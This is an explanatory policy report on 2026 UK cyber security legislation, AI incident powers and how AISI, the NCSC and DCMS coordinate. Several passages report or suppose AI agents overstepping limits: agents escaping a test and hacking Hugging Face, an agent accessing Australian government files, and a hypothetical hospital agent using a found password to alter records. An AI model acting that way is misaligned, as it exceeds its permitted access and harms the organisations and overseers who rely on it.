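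An order could also delay the purchase or replacement of a product that a service needs, and might disrupt the service itself, as DCMS acknowledged. A hospital that had to remove its patient monitors would first need to find others. The requirement to allow a reasonable time for compliance should help, although the minister decides what is reasonable.

Vendor directions deal with one supplier and one customer at a time, and they can remove a dangerous product without ensuring that a safe alternative exists. Some peers wanted a broader approach to foreign technology. Baroness Kidron and Baroness Ludford each proposed that the government publish a "digital sovereignty" strategy covering the country's dependence on foreign suppliers and how the government would reduce it. Kidron's version would also have measured that dependence on a public dashboard.

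Horton thought the practical effect of the new powers would depend on how the government implemented them, and that Parliament's concerns might influence the safeguards. That view is reasonable because regulations and guidance will determine which companies are covered, how long decisions take and which purchases companies should refer.

### Who would give the orders?

One August amendment would give the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, the same direction powers as the secretary of state. The secretary of state would keep those powers, so Nandy could still issue directions from DCMS. The amendment covers both general and vendor directions, but not the powers to extend the NIS rules or set regulators' priorities, which belong to the secretary of state alone.

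DCMS explained in its memorandum on the amendment that the powers might be exercised from DCMS or from the Cabinet Office, and that "it is yet to be decided". The reorganisation therefore partly explains the amendment, because the choice between those two ministries arose only after Burnham moved cyber security policy to DCMS. But the memorandum does not mention DSIT's abolition, and there is a separate reason to involve the Cabinet Office. An order to remove a supplier's equipment from hospitals, ports and power stations would affect several ministries, and the Cabinet Office is better placed than DCMS to settle their disagreements.

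If the Cabinet Office took over the directions, a water company would follow rules made by DCMS, while the Cabinet Office decided whether it had to remove its sensors. The industry's complaint about losing a single point of contact would then be stronger. There is a precedent for leaving the power with DCMS, since the 2021 telecoms law dates from when the culture department was responsible for cyber security policy.

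### Other changes in August

Ministers also wanted to be able to give general directions to more companies. As introduced, the Bill let them give these orders only to companies it regulated. The August amendments would extend them to any company that ministers specified as essential, or as a supplier of something essential. DCMS said this would suit companies that already follow other cyber security rules that do not let ministers give orders.

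The amendment could also affect supermarkets and carmakers, which the Bill otherwise leaves out. Baroness Northover and Baroness Harding had proposed bringing large food retailers, food manufacturers and vehicle makers fully within the law. Under the government's amendment, ministers could order a supermarket chain to deal with an attack that threatened national security, but this would do little to prevent attacks because the chain would have no continuing duty to secure its systems or report incidents. In November, the Lords' National Resilience Committee was still urging ministers to "widen the scope of cyber security regulation" and to ensure regulators had enough resources to enforce it, Martin reported.

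A smaller change affects which incidents companies must report. Under the earlier text, companies had to consider whether an incident had compromised data relating to a service's users. The government removed the reference to users, so companies must now consider any data relating to the service. Howse (2026) describes this as a broader test in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. For instance, if an intruder copied a managed service provider's network plans but no customer records, that would now count towards the decision to report.

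The government also proposed to loosen the rules by exempting companies that can remotely control large amounts of electricity use but do not help balance the grid. Without this change, a firm could come under the rules simply because it can switch off enough car chargers.

### The clause on AI incidents

The second main set of amendments, on 19 October, would help the government understand how AI-related cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper. A week earlier, Narayan had told MPs that the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

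Such a power could fill a gap in the Bill's existing reporting duties. If an electricity company used an AI agent to schedule maintenance and the agent switched off a safety alarm, the company could tell its regulator which alarm was disabled and when, but probably not why. The agent's developer is more likely to have the test results and technical records that would explain it, but may have no duty to report anything.

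In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) describes the clause much more broadly. She writes that the government would have wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, and that companies that refused could face sanctions.

The two accounts differ mainly over what the power is for. Telecompaper describes it as a way to learn from incidents, and Smith as a way to regulate AI companies in general. Investigators would need access to a model in either case. But developers would have much less to worry about if officials could use the power only after an incident, rather than whenever they liked, so the trigger matters more than what investigators can demand. The secondary legislation due to follow will also matter, because ministers could use it to define AI-related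 incidents narrowly or broadly.

Peers had asked for considerably more in August. Their proposals included:

- **Emergency shutdown.** Ministers could take powers to order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system if it contributed to a compromise of computer systems that posed a catastrophic risk. They would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Operators that failed to prepare for such an order would commit a crime.
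- **Approval before release.** AISI would have to approve AI products that counted as digital services under the NIS Regulations before companies offered them in the UK. Developers would have to show that their products could not, for example, evade human control or attack critical infrastructure on their own.
- **Standards and inspection.** AISI could set safety standards for certain advanced systems, inspect them and suspend their use if they posed a material risk to essential services.

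The last of these, from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, most resembles the clause Smith describes. The government had also shown some interest in the first. Howse reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Telecompaper summarises the October announcement as being about understanding and preventing incidents, a more modest aim than a shutdown power.

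*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a mixed industry reaction to the shutdown proposal, with support for its aim of protecting national security but criticism that British firms would still depend too heavily on foreign technology. Turning off a dangerous foreign system would protect a hospital from it, but might also leave the hospital without a tool it needed.

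### Would the clause reach AI companies abroad?

Smith argues that the Bill would apply to AI developers anywhere in the world because of its rules for critical suppliers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, she writes, a regulator could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. She thinks the same could happen when a company builds on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

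The first part of her argument is plausible for some developers. But the use of a developer's model would not be enough by itself, because a regulator could designate only a direct supplier whose failure could cause serious disruption. A foreign company whose model helps to run an electricity network might meet that test, but a company whose chatbot drafts the electricity company's emails would not.

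Her argument about open-weight models is weaker. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract or contact with the developer, so it is hard to see how the developer supplies the company directly.

Enforcement would be harder still. A large American developer with offices and customers in Britain has good reasons to cooperate with a British investigation, but a Chinese developer with neither could ignore a demand for information, and the UK would have little to threaten it with. Vendor directions might be more useful in that case, because ministers would give the order to the British customer. Under the August text, the supplier can be based anywhere, and directions can cover services as well as equipment. Ministers could therefore tell a hospital to stop using a foreign AI service without the developer's cooperation.

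Smith's main concern is that more regulation would delay British access to the best models, which companies need for their own defence. She points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find the flaws in PHP in October. She also cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures suggest that regulation may already discourage some releases, but the research came before the investigation power, so it does not show how that power would affect them.

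She also complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, on Monday 26 October. The criticism is fair for detailed scrutiny in the Lords, because ministers had tabled the clause only a week before, but less fair for the Commons, where MPs could debate any changes the Lords made when the Bill returned to them on 24 November.

### Limits on sharing information

The Bill gives regulators more freedom to share what they learn from companies, including with authorities in other countries. Incident reports can contain details of weaknesses that a company has not yet fixed, and sometimes information about individuals. In August, Lord Alton and three other peers proposed barring regulators from sharing information with any country that the secretary of state determined could not guarantee a fair trial. They also wanted to prevent disclosures that could lead to an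 unfair trial anywhere. The secretary of state would have consulted experts and civil society groups, and reported to Parliament each year.

In October, the government proposed a simpler limit. According to Telecompaper, it would let regulators share information internationally only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The European Economic Area is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

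During an attack, a regulator can follow a fixed list more easily than it can judge another country's courts. The list also keeps British companies' reports away from hostile governments without anyone having to declare those governments unfair. But it leaves out friendly countries such as Japan and South Korea, which make much of the technology that British companies use. It also assumes that sharing with a listed country is always safe, whereas Alton's second test would have considered the consequences of each disclosure.

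### What did the two Houses still disagree about?

The Commons and the Lords had still not agreed on the whole text after 24 November. The most likely points of dispute are regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers, the subjects of the government's two defeats in the Lords in October.

A compromise on reviews should be easy to reach. The Bill already required ministers to report on how the law was working at least every five years, and Clement-Jones had proposed in August that they report every three. More frequent reports would take officials some time but would not limit what ministers could do.

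The register is more difficult because it conflicts with the approach behind vendor directions. A public list of hostile powers would help companies avoid risky suppliers before signing a contract, and might reduce the need for directions. But the government would have to publicly label countries it trades and negotiates with as hostile. Vendor directions let ministers act against a supplier without commenting on its home country, and ministers are unlikely to give up that discretion willingly.

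### Which changes were new?

Foreign suppliers were already a concern before Burnham took office. The Bill had included a power to ban products since November 2025. In June, MPs debated a proposal to review the risks from foreign states that own or control regulated companies, according to a UK Parliament transcript. On 14 July, Narayan wrote to MPs about the threat from internet-of-things modules, the components that connect machines such as meters and vehicles to a network, according to UK Parliament's document list. Officials probably also started work on vendor directions under DSIT, because five weeks in the summer is very little time to design a new legal framework and draft 64 amendments.

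The AI clause seems newer. Ministers were still exploring their options in September and tabled it in October, after peers had proposed several versions. The limits on sharing information also followed a proposal from peers. Starmer's government might have made both changes too, since the same peers would have asked for them and AI systems would have been just as capable. The reorganisation explains only the uncertainty over which ministry would give the orders.

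Ministers were already changing cyber security plans under pressure before the new government took office in July. They had moved to soften the telecoms protections they proposed after Salt Typhoon. Companies had opposed those protections, partly because of the cost. Lloyd was responsible for that change and for the tougher powers over suppliers that the government proposed in August. Her record suggests that the cost to industry may influence the final rules more than the change of prime minister or department. Companies can raise the cost again when the government consults on the regulations.

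## Can AI security and cyber security be coordinated from separate departments?

Separate departments have so far made policy on AI and cyber security together. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and DCMS announced a joint package on the risks from AI, and a week later ministers tabled a related amendment to the Bill. It is less clear whether the same bodies could handle an emergency together. In the package, they promised a specialist capability for serious incidents involving AI agents, but ministers did not say who would take charge of such an incident.

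### Why the two subjects overlap

AI makes it easier to find software flaws, which attackers can use to break in and defenders can repair if they find them first. In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, including the NCSC, made both points in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected AI to improve defence over time, but wrote that it was already making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated.

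Attackers have an advantage in timing. According to the law firm Crowell's summary of an NCSC assessment, AI is shortening the already brief period between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in their November report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that using AI to find flaws protects key services only if someone can identify the affected systems and install a fix. That is hard in a government where more than a quarter of the technology is outdated.

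AI systems are themselves targets, as Agarwal pointed out, and they can also cause security incidents when nobody is attacking. In June, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics accessed files on an Australian government website, according to *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026). In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

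In November the NCSC warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. On 30 November Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham gave no totals, and some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

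Much of this work needs only one of the two bodies. The NCSC can tell a water company to replace an unsupported server without consulting AISI, and the NCSC has stressed that the recent AI-assisted attacks did not use new kinds of weakness. Other decisions need both:

- **Warnings about a new model.** AISI can measure whether a model is able to break into a test network. The NCSC knows from past incidents which real networks have similar weaknesses. Ministers would need both kinds of knowledge to decide whether to warn hospitals before the model's release.
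- **Advice on using AI agents in essential services.** The NCSC understands how to limit an intruder's access to a power company's systems. AISI is better placed to judge whether an agent would respect such limits.
- **Response to an incident caused by an agent.** The NCSC can help to contain the damage, and AISI can help to work out why the agent behaved as it did and whether others are likely to do the same.

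### The arguments for and against the split

Agarwal and Carter told SC Magazine UK that dividing AI from cyber security could weaken coordination. For example, a hospital that wants to install an AI agent could receive security guidance from the NCSC, test results from AISI and legal duties from DCMS. Each body has its own priorities and budget, so these could arrive at different times or contradict each other. If the agent then caused harm, each body could argue that another was responsible for the missing safeguard.

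Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found a similar problem elsewhere in AI policy. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as patchy and confused, with many regulators dealing with some AI harms and no single body coordinating them. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. The report came out eight weeks after Burnham announced the end of DSIT, but the gaps it describes had developed over a much longer period.

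The counterargument is that AI security has more influence at the centre of government. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) linked his seat at the cabinet table to the government's duty to keep the country safe. The AI Taskforce, chaired by former science minister Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham.

AISI has the prime minister's attention. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it was highly uncertain about this. He read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day and published it that afternoon. He also proposed four principles for international talks on AI, including rapid incident reporting by developers and independent checks on how they manage risks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's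 Office, 2026) presents human control over AI as the core principle.

AISI might have received the same attention from within DSIT, though. Burnham quoted the NCSC's figures in the same answer, and the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency rather than the Cabinet Office. A better test of AISI's new position is whether other ministries act on its findings, but there is little public evidence on that yet.

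Access to unreleased models is another possible benefit. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from the latest models, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). By 12 October AISI was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan told MPs that this followed weeks of work with developers and the US government, including a gathering that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations. A minister who attends cabinet probably carries more weight in such talks than a junior DSIT minister would have. But even after Burnham's reorganisation, AISI still depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government.

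### What did the October package contain?

Narayan announced the package in a speech at Imperial College London, with a written statement to Parliament on the same day. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release that the four bodies issued together, quotes both Narayan and Lloyd. The main measures were at very different stages:

| Measure | Who leads | Who pays | Latest known stage |
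|---|---|---|---|
| Using the most advanced AI to find and fix flaws in government systems | Narayan, Lloyd and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, jointly | Not stated | Two pilots produced results; ministers announced an extension |
| Responding to serious incidents involving AI agents | Cabinet Office is developing plans with AISI, the NCSC and DCMS; nobody named to lead a response | Not stated | Planning |
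| AI protections in the Bill | DCMS, which sponsors the Bill | Not stated | Amendment tabled on 19 October |
| Testing new AI models | AISI | AISI, which received a further £120 million on 24 October | Under way |
| Checking developers' claims about their systems | Cabinet Office | Not stated | Exploratory |

**Finding flaws in government systems.** This measure has the most evidence of delivery. In two pilots across 18 departments, the Government Cyber Unit, which DSIT set up to protect the public sector, used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories. Narayan did not say how serious the flaws were, so the total may include many that an attacker could never have used.

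Narayan also said that a central monitoring service had helped to cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Repair time is a more useful measure than the number of flaws, because a flaw is dangerous until someone repairs it. However, the reduction is weaker as evidence that the new arrangements work. The unit had been running the pilots for months by October, so at least some of the work probably began when AI and cyber security were both in DSIT.

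Three ministers now share the lead on extending the programme. Narayan said in his speech that he, the cyber minister and the security minister would direct the "urgent use" of advanced AI to protect government systems. He added that Jarvis would lead a cross-government programme against cyber attacks, "including from AI". Those two jobs overlap, so a department seeking help with a flaw could reasonably approach any of the three ministers, as could a committee asking why a flaw remained.

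Narayan's written statement gave no budget for the extension. The January plan for the public sector had already promised the Government Cyber Unit more than £210 million, some of which may pay for the extension. The £130 million for cyber defence that HM Treasury announced on 24 October was for the National Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, two programmes with a similar purpose. The government will therefore have several projects that use AI to look for weaknesses. They could share tools and findings, but they could also examine the same systems twice.

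**Changes to the Bill.** On 12 October, ministers were only considering how the law could deal better with AI, including how companies could report near misses, how organisations could reduce AI risks and how investigators could learn from incidents. Seven days later, the government tabled its amendment on AI-related incidents.

This is the best evidence that the split need not slow decisions. The AI minister, in the Cabinet Office, announced the review, while DCMS was responsible for the Bill and had its own minister taking it through the Lords. The two departments must have agreed on a text quickly, or had one largely ready before the speech. Peers had already pressed them to act, and the Bill gave them a deadline. Departments may cooperate less readily on the regulations and guidance, which have no such deadline.

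Carla Baker, who works on UK policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the rules defined an incident. She added that an organisation has to notice what an agent is doing before it can report it. The Australian government website incident took months to come to light, so a 24-hour deadline that starts only when a company notices the problem would not have helped.

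### Who would take charge of an AI incident?

The response capability would draw most heavily on the bodies that Burnham separated. According to the joint press release, an incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to, and the government would need new expertise to deal with one. Narayan told MPs that the Cabinet Office was "developing our plans" with the NCSC, DCMS and AISI, which describes planning rather than an existing team.

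Suppose several hospital trusts use the same AI agent to arrange appointments. The agent at one trust finds an administrator's password in a shared file and uses it to change records at another trust. It does this to complete its assigned task, and no criminal is involved.

The NCSC could treat this as an intrusion and help the trusts cut off access. AISI could ask the developer for technical records and test whether the same agent would do the same thing elsewhere. The health department, as the NHS's regulator, would want a report from the trusts. DCMS would be responsible for the general rules on reporting. The Cabinet Office would probably want to brief the prime minister.

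Somebody would then have to decide whether to tell every hospital in the country to switch the agent off. The NCSC is used to giving urgent advice, but it may not know whether the fault lies in the model or in one trust's setup. AISI may know more about the model but has no role in running hospitals. If the agent was still active, an hour's delay in agreeing which body should lead could matter more than either body's expertise.

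The government could settle this in advance without moving either body. It could make the NCSC responsible for containing every incident, with AISI advising it on the model, or put one minister in charge above a certain level of harm. The government has not published an answer after less than two months, which leaves the arrangement that depends most on the departments' cooperation untested. This does not show that the departments disagree, since Narayan promised to build on the plans "in the weeks and months ahead".

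### What did MPs criticise?

On 4 September, before the package, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack on Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. She addressed it to Narayan at both his departments, the Cabinet Office and BIST.

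Later that month the government still had no settled position on AI regulation. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked about its approach, Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The harshest criticism came two days after the package. Byrne's committee questioned officials on 13 October and announced a long inquiry the next day. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". If he described their evidence fairly, the package was a set of first steps without an agreed strategy.

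The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the director of AISI, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office and a senior official from BIST as witnesses. It lists nobody from DCMS or the NCSC, although both had put their names to the package the day before. The committee also planned to examine the Bill's new AI protections. It may have chosen to concentrate on AI developers and the ministry it oversees. But if MPs put AI questions to one set of officials and questions about the Bill to another, they will find it harder to tell whether the two sets agree.

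The committee's November report identified ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI safety. The gaps included:

- no legal power to obtain access to new models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt the use of a dangerous system

Most of these are gaps in the law rather than failures of coordination. The report states that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or act when AISI disagrees with their safety assessments. Keeping AISI and cyber security in one department would not have given AISI the power to compel either. But the committee also asked for a clear strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together. That is partly a request for coordination, because DCMS is responsible for the Bill while the Cabinet Office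 would have to consider any wider AI law.

There is little public evidence of the conflicting guidance that Agarwal feared. The NCSC and AISI do share some interests, and in October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to the list of problems it wants researchers to work on. This could lead to duplication, but the NCSC needs its own AI specialists to understand and use what AISI finds.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

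In his October speech, Narayan called a breach of the UK's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable". Just over six weeks later, on 26 November, a cyber attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, and they were still unavailable on 1 December. Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost.

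Ministers described AI's part in the attack with different degrees of certainty. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street used the more cautious wording that day. Pat McFadden, now the work and pensions secretary, said his department believed that AI tools had enabled the attack.

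The government did not name the agency that had made this assessment. The NCSC and AISI should be able to help each other with such questions, since the NCSC studies how intruders behave and AISI studies what models can do. Without knowing who reached the conclusion, outsiders cannot judge whether the two bodies worked together or how strong the evidence was. Ministers also did not explain whether people had used AI to help them or an AI agent had carried out the attack itself. This would affect whether a similar case would need the planned response capability.

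The clearest contradiction was within Burnham's own answer, and a single technology department would not have prevented it. The split is therefore not a convincing explanation for the mixed messages. The lack of a named agency is more relevant to the reorganisation, although governments often withhold such details early in an investigation.

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Martin found it unclear how the investigation would differ from the normal procedure after an attack. The review also largely overlaps with the January plan, under which departments were already supposed to assess and improve their security. An order from the prime minister may make reluctant departments move faster than a request from DCMS would. But if they cooperate only when the prime minister intervenes, DCMS may lack the authority to run the programme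 in ordinary times.

### Who responded to the encryption weaknesses?

A few days later, UK bodies had to respond to two announcements about encryption. On 30 November Anthropic described a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the new methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The NSA gave no details, so it was unclear whether the two were connected.

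The NCSC answered that question the next day, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports him as saying that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not identify the algorithms. The same day, the NCSC published *Cryptographic agility* (2026), its advice on designing systems so that their owners can replace one encryption method with another.

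Downing Street agreed with the NSA that the risk was serious but neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Burnham's spokesperson said that banks and the makers of phones and web browsers would make the necessary changes, and that people should keep their devices up to date. Whitehouse had similarly told people to rely on automatic updates.

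The response was quick and consistent, but it hardly tested coordination between AISI, the NCSC and DCMS, because neither AISI nor DCMS had a prominent part in it. The NCSC handled the technical questions and Downing Street reassured the public.

AISI's low profile may reflect how Britain learned of the discovery, even though AI companies had disclosed the discoveries and AISI tests such companies' models. Whitehouse said the NCSC had heard from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred to the NSA any questions about who had made the discovery. AISI may also have known, but the confirmed route to Britain was through the intelligence agencies.

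The UK therefore depended more on what the US government chose to share than on how Burnham had arranged his departments, and that dependence may grow. The news outlet Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as working like "a secret regulatory regime" (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*). If companies take their most sensitive findings to the NSA, AISI's own tests will be most useful when they find something the companies have missed or not disclosed.

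DCMS may have to act later, during the move to post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. It kept that date even though the NSA had told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has this protection, according to Whitehouse, but the rest includes traffic from systems that their owners cannot update automatically.

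The deadlines are optional for most companies because the NCSC can advise but cannot make law, although Whitehouse said of them, "These aren't optional". DCMS could recommend the deadlines in the code of practice that the Bill allows, or ask Parliament to approve them as a legal requirement for essential services. DCMS would need the NCSC to specify which systems should change first, and AISI could help judge whether advances in AI had made 2030 too late.
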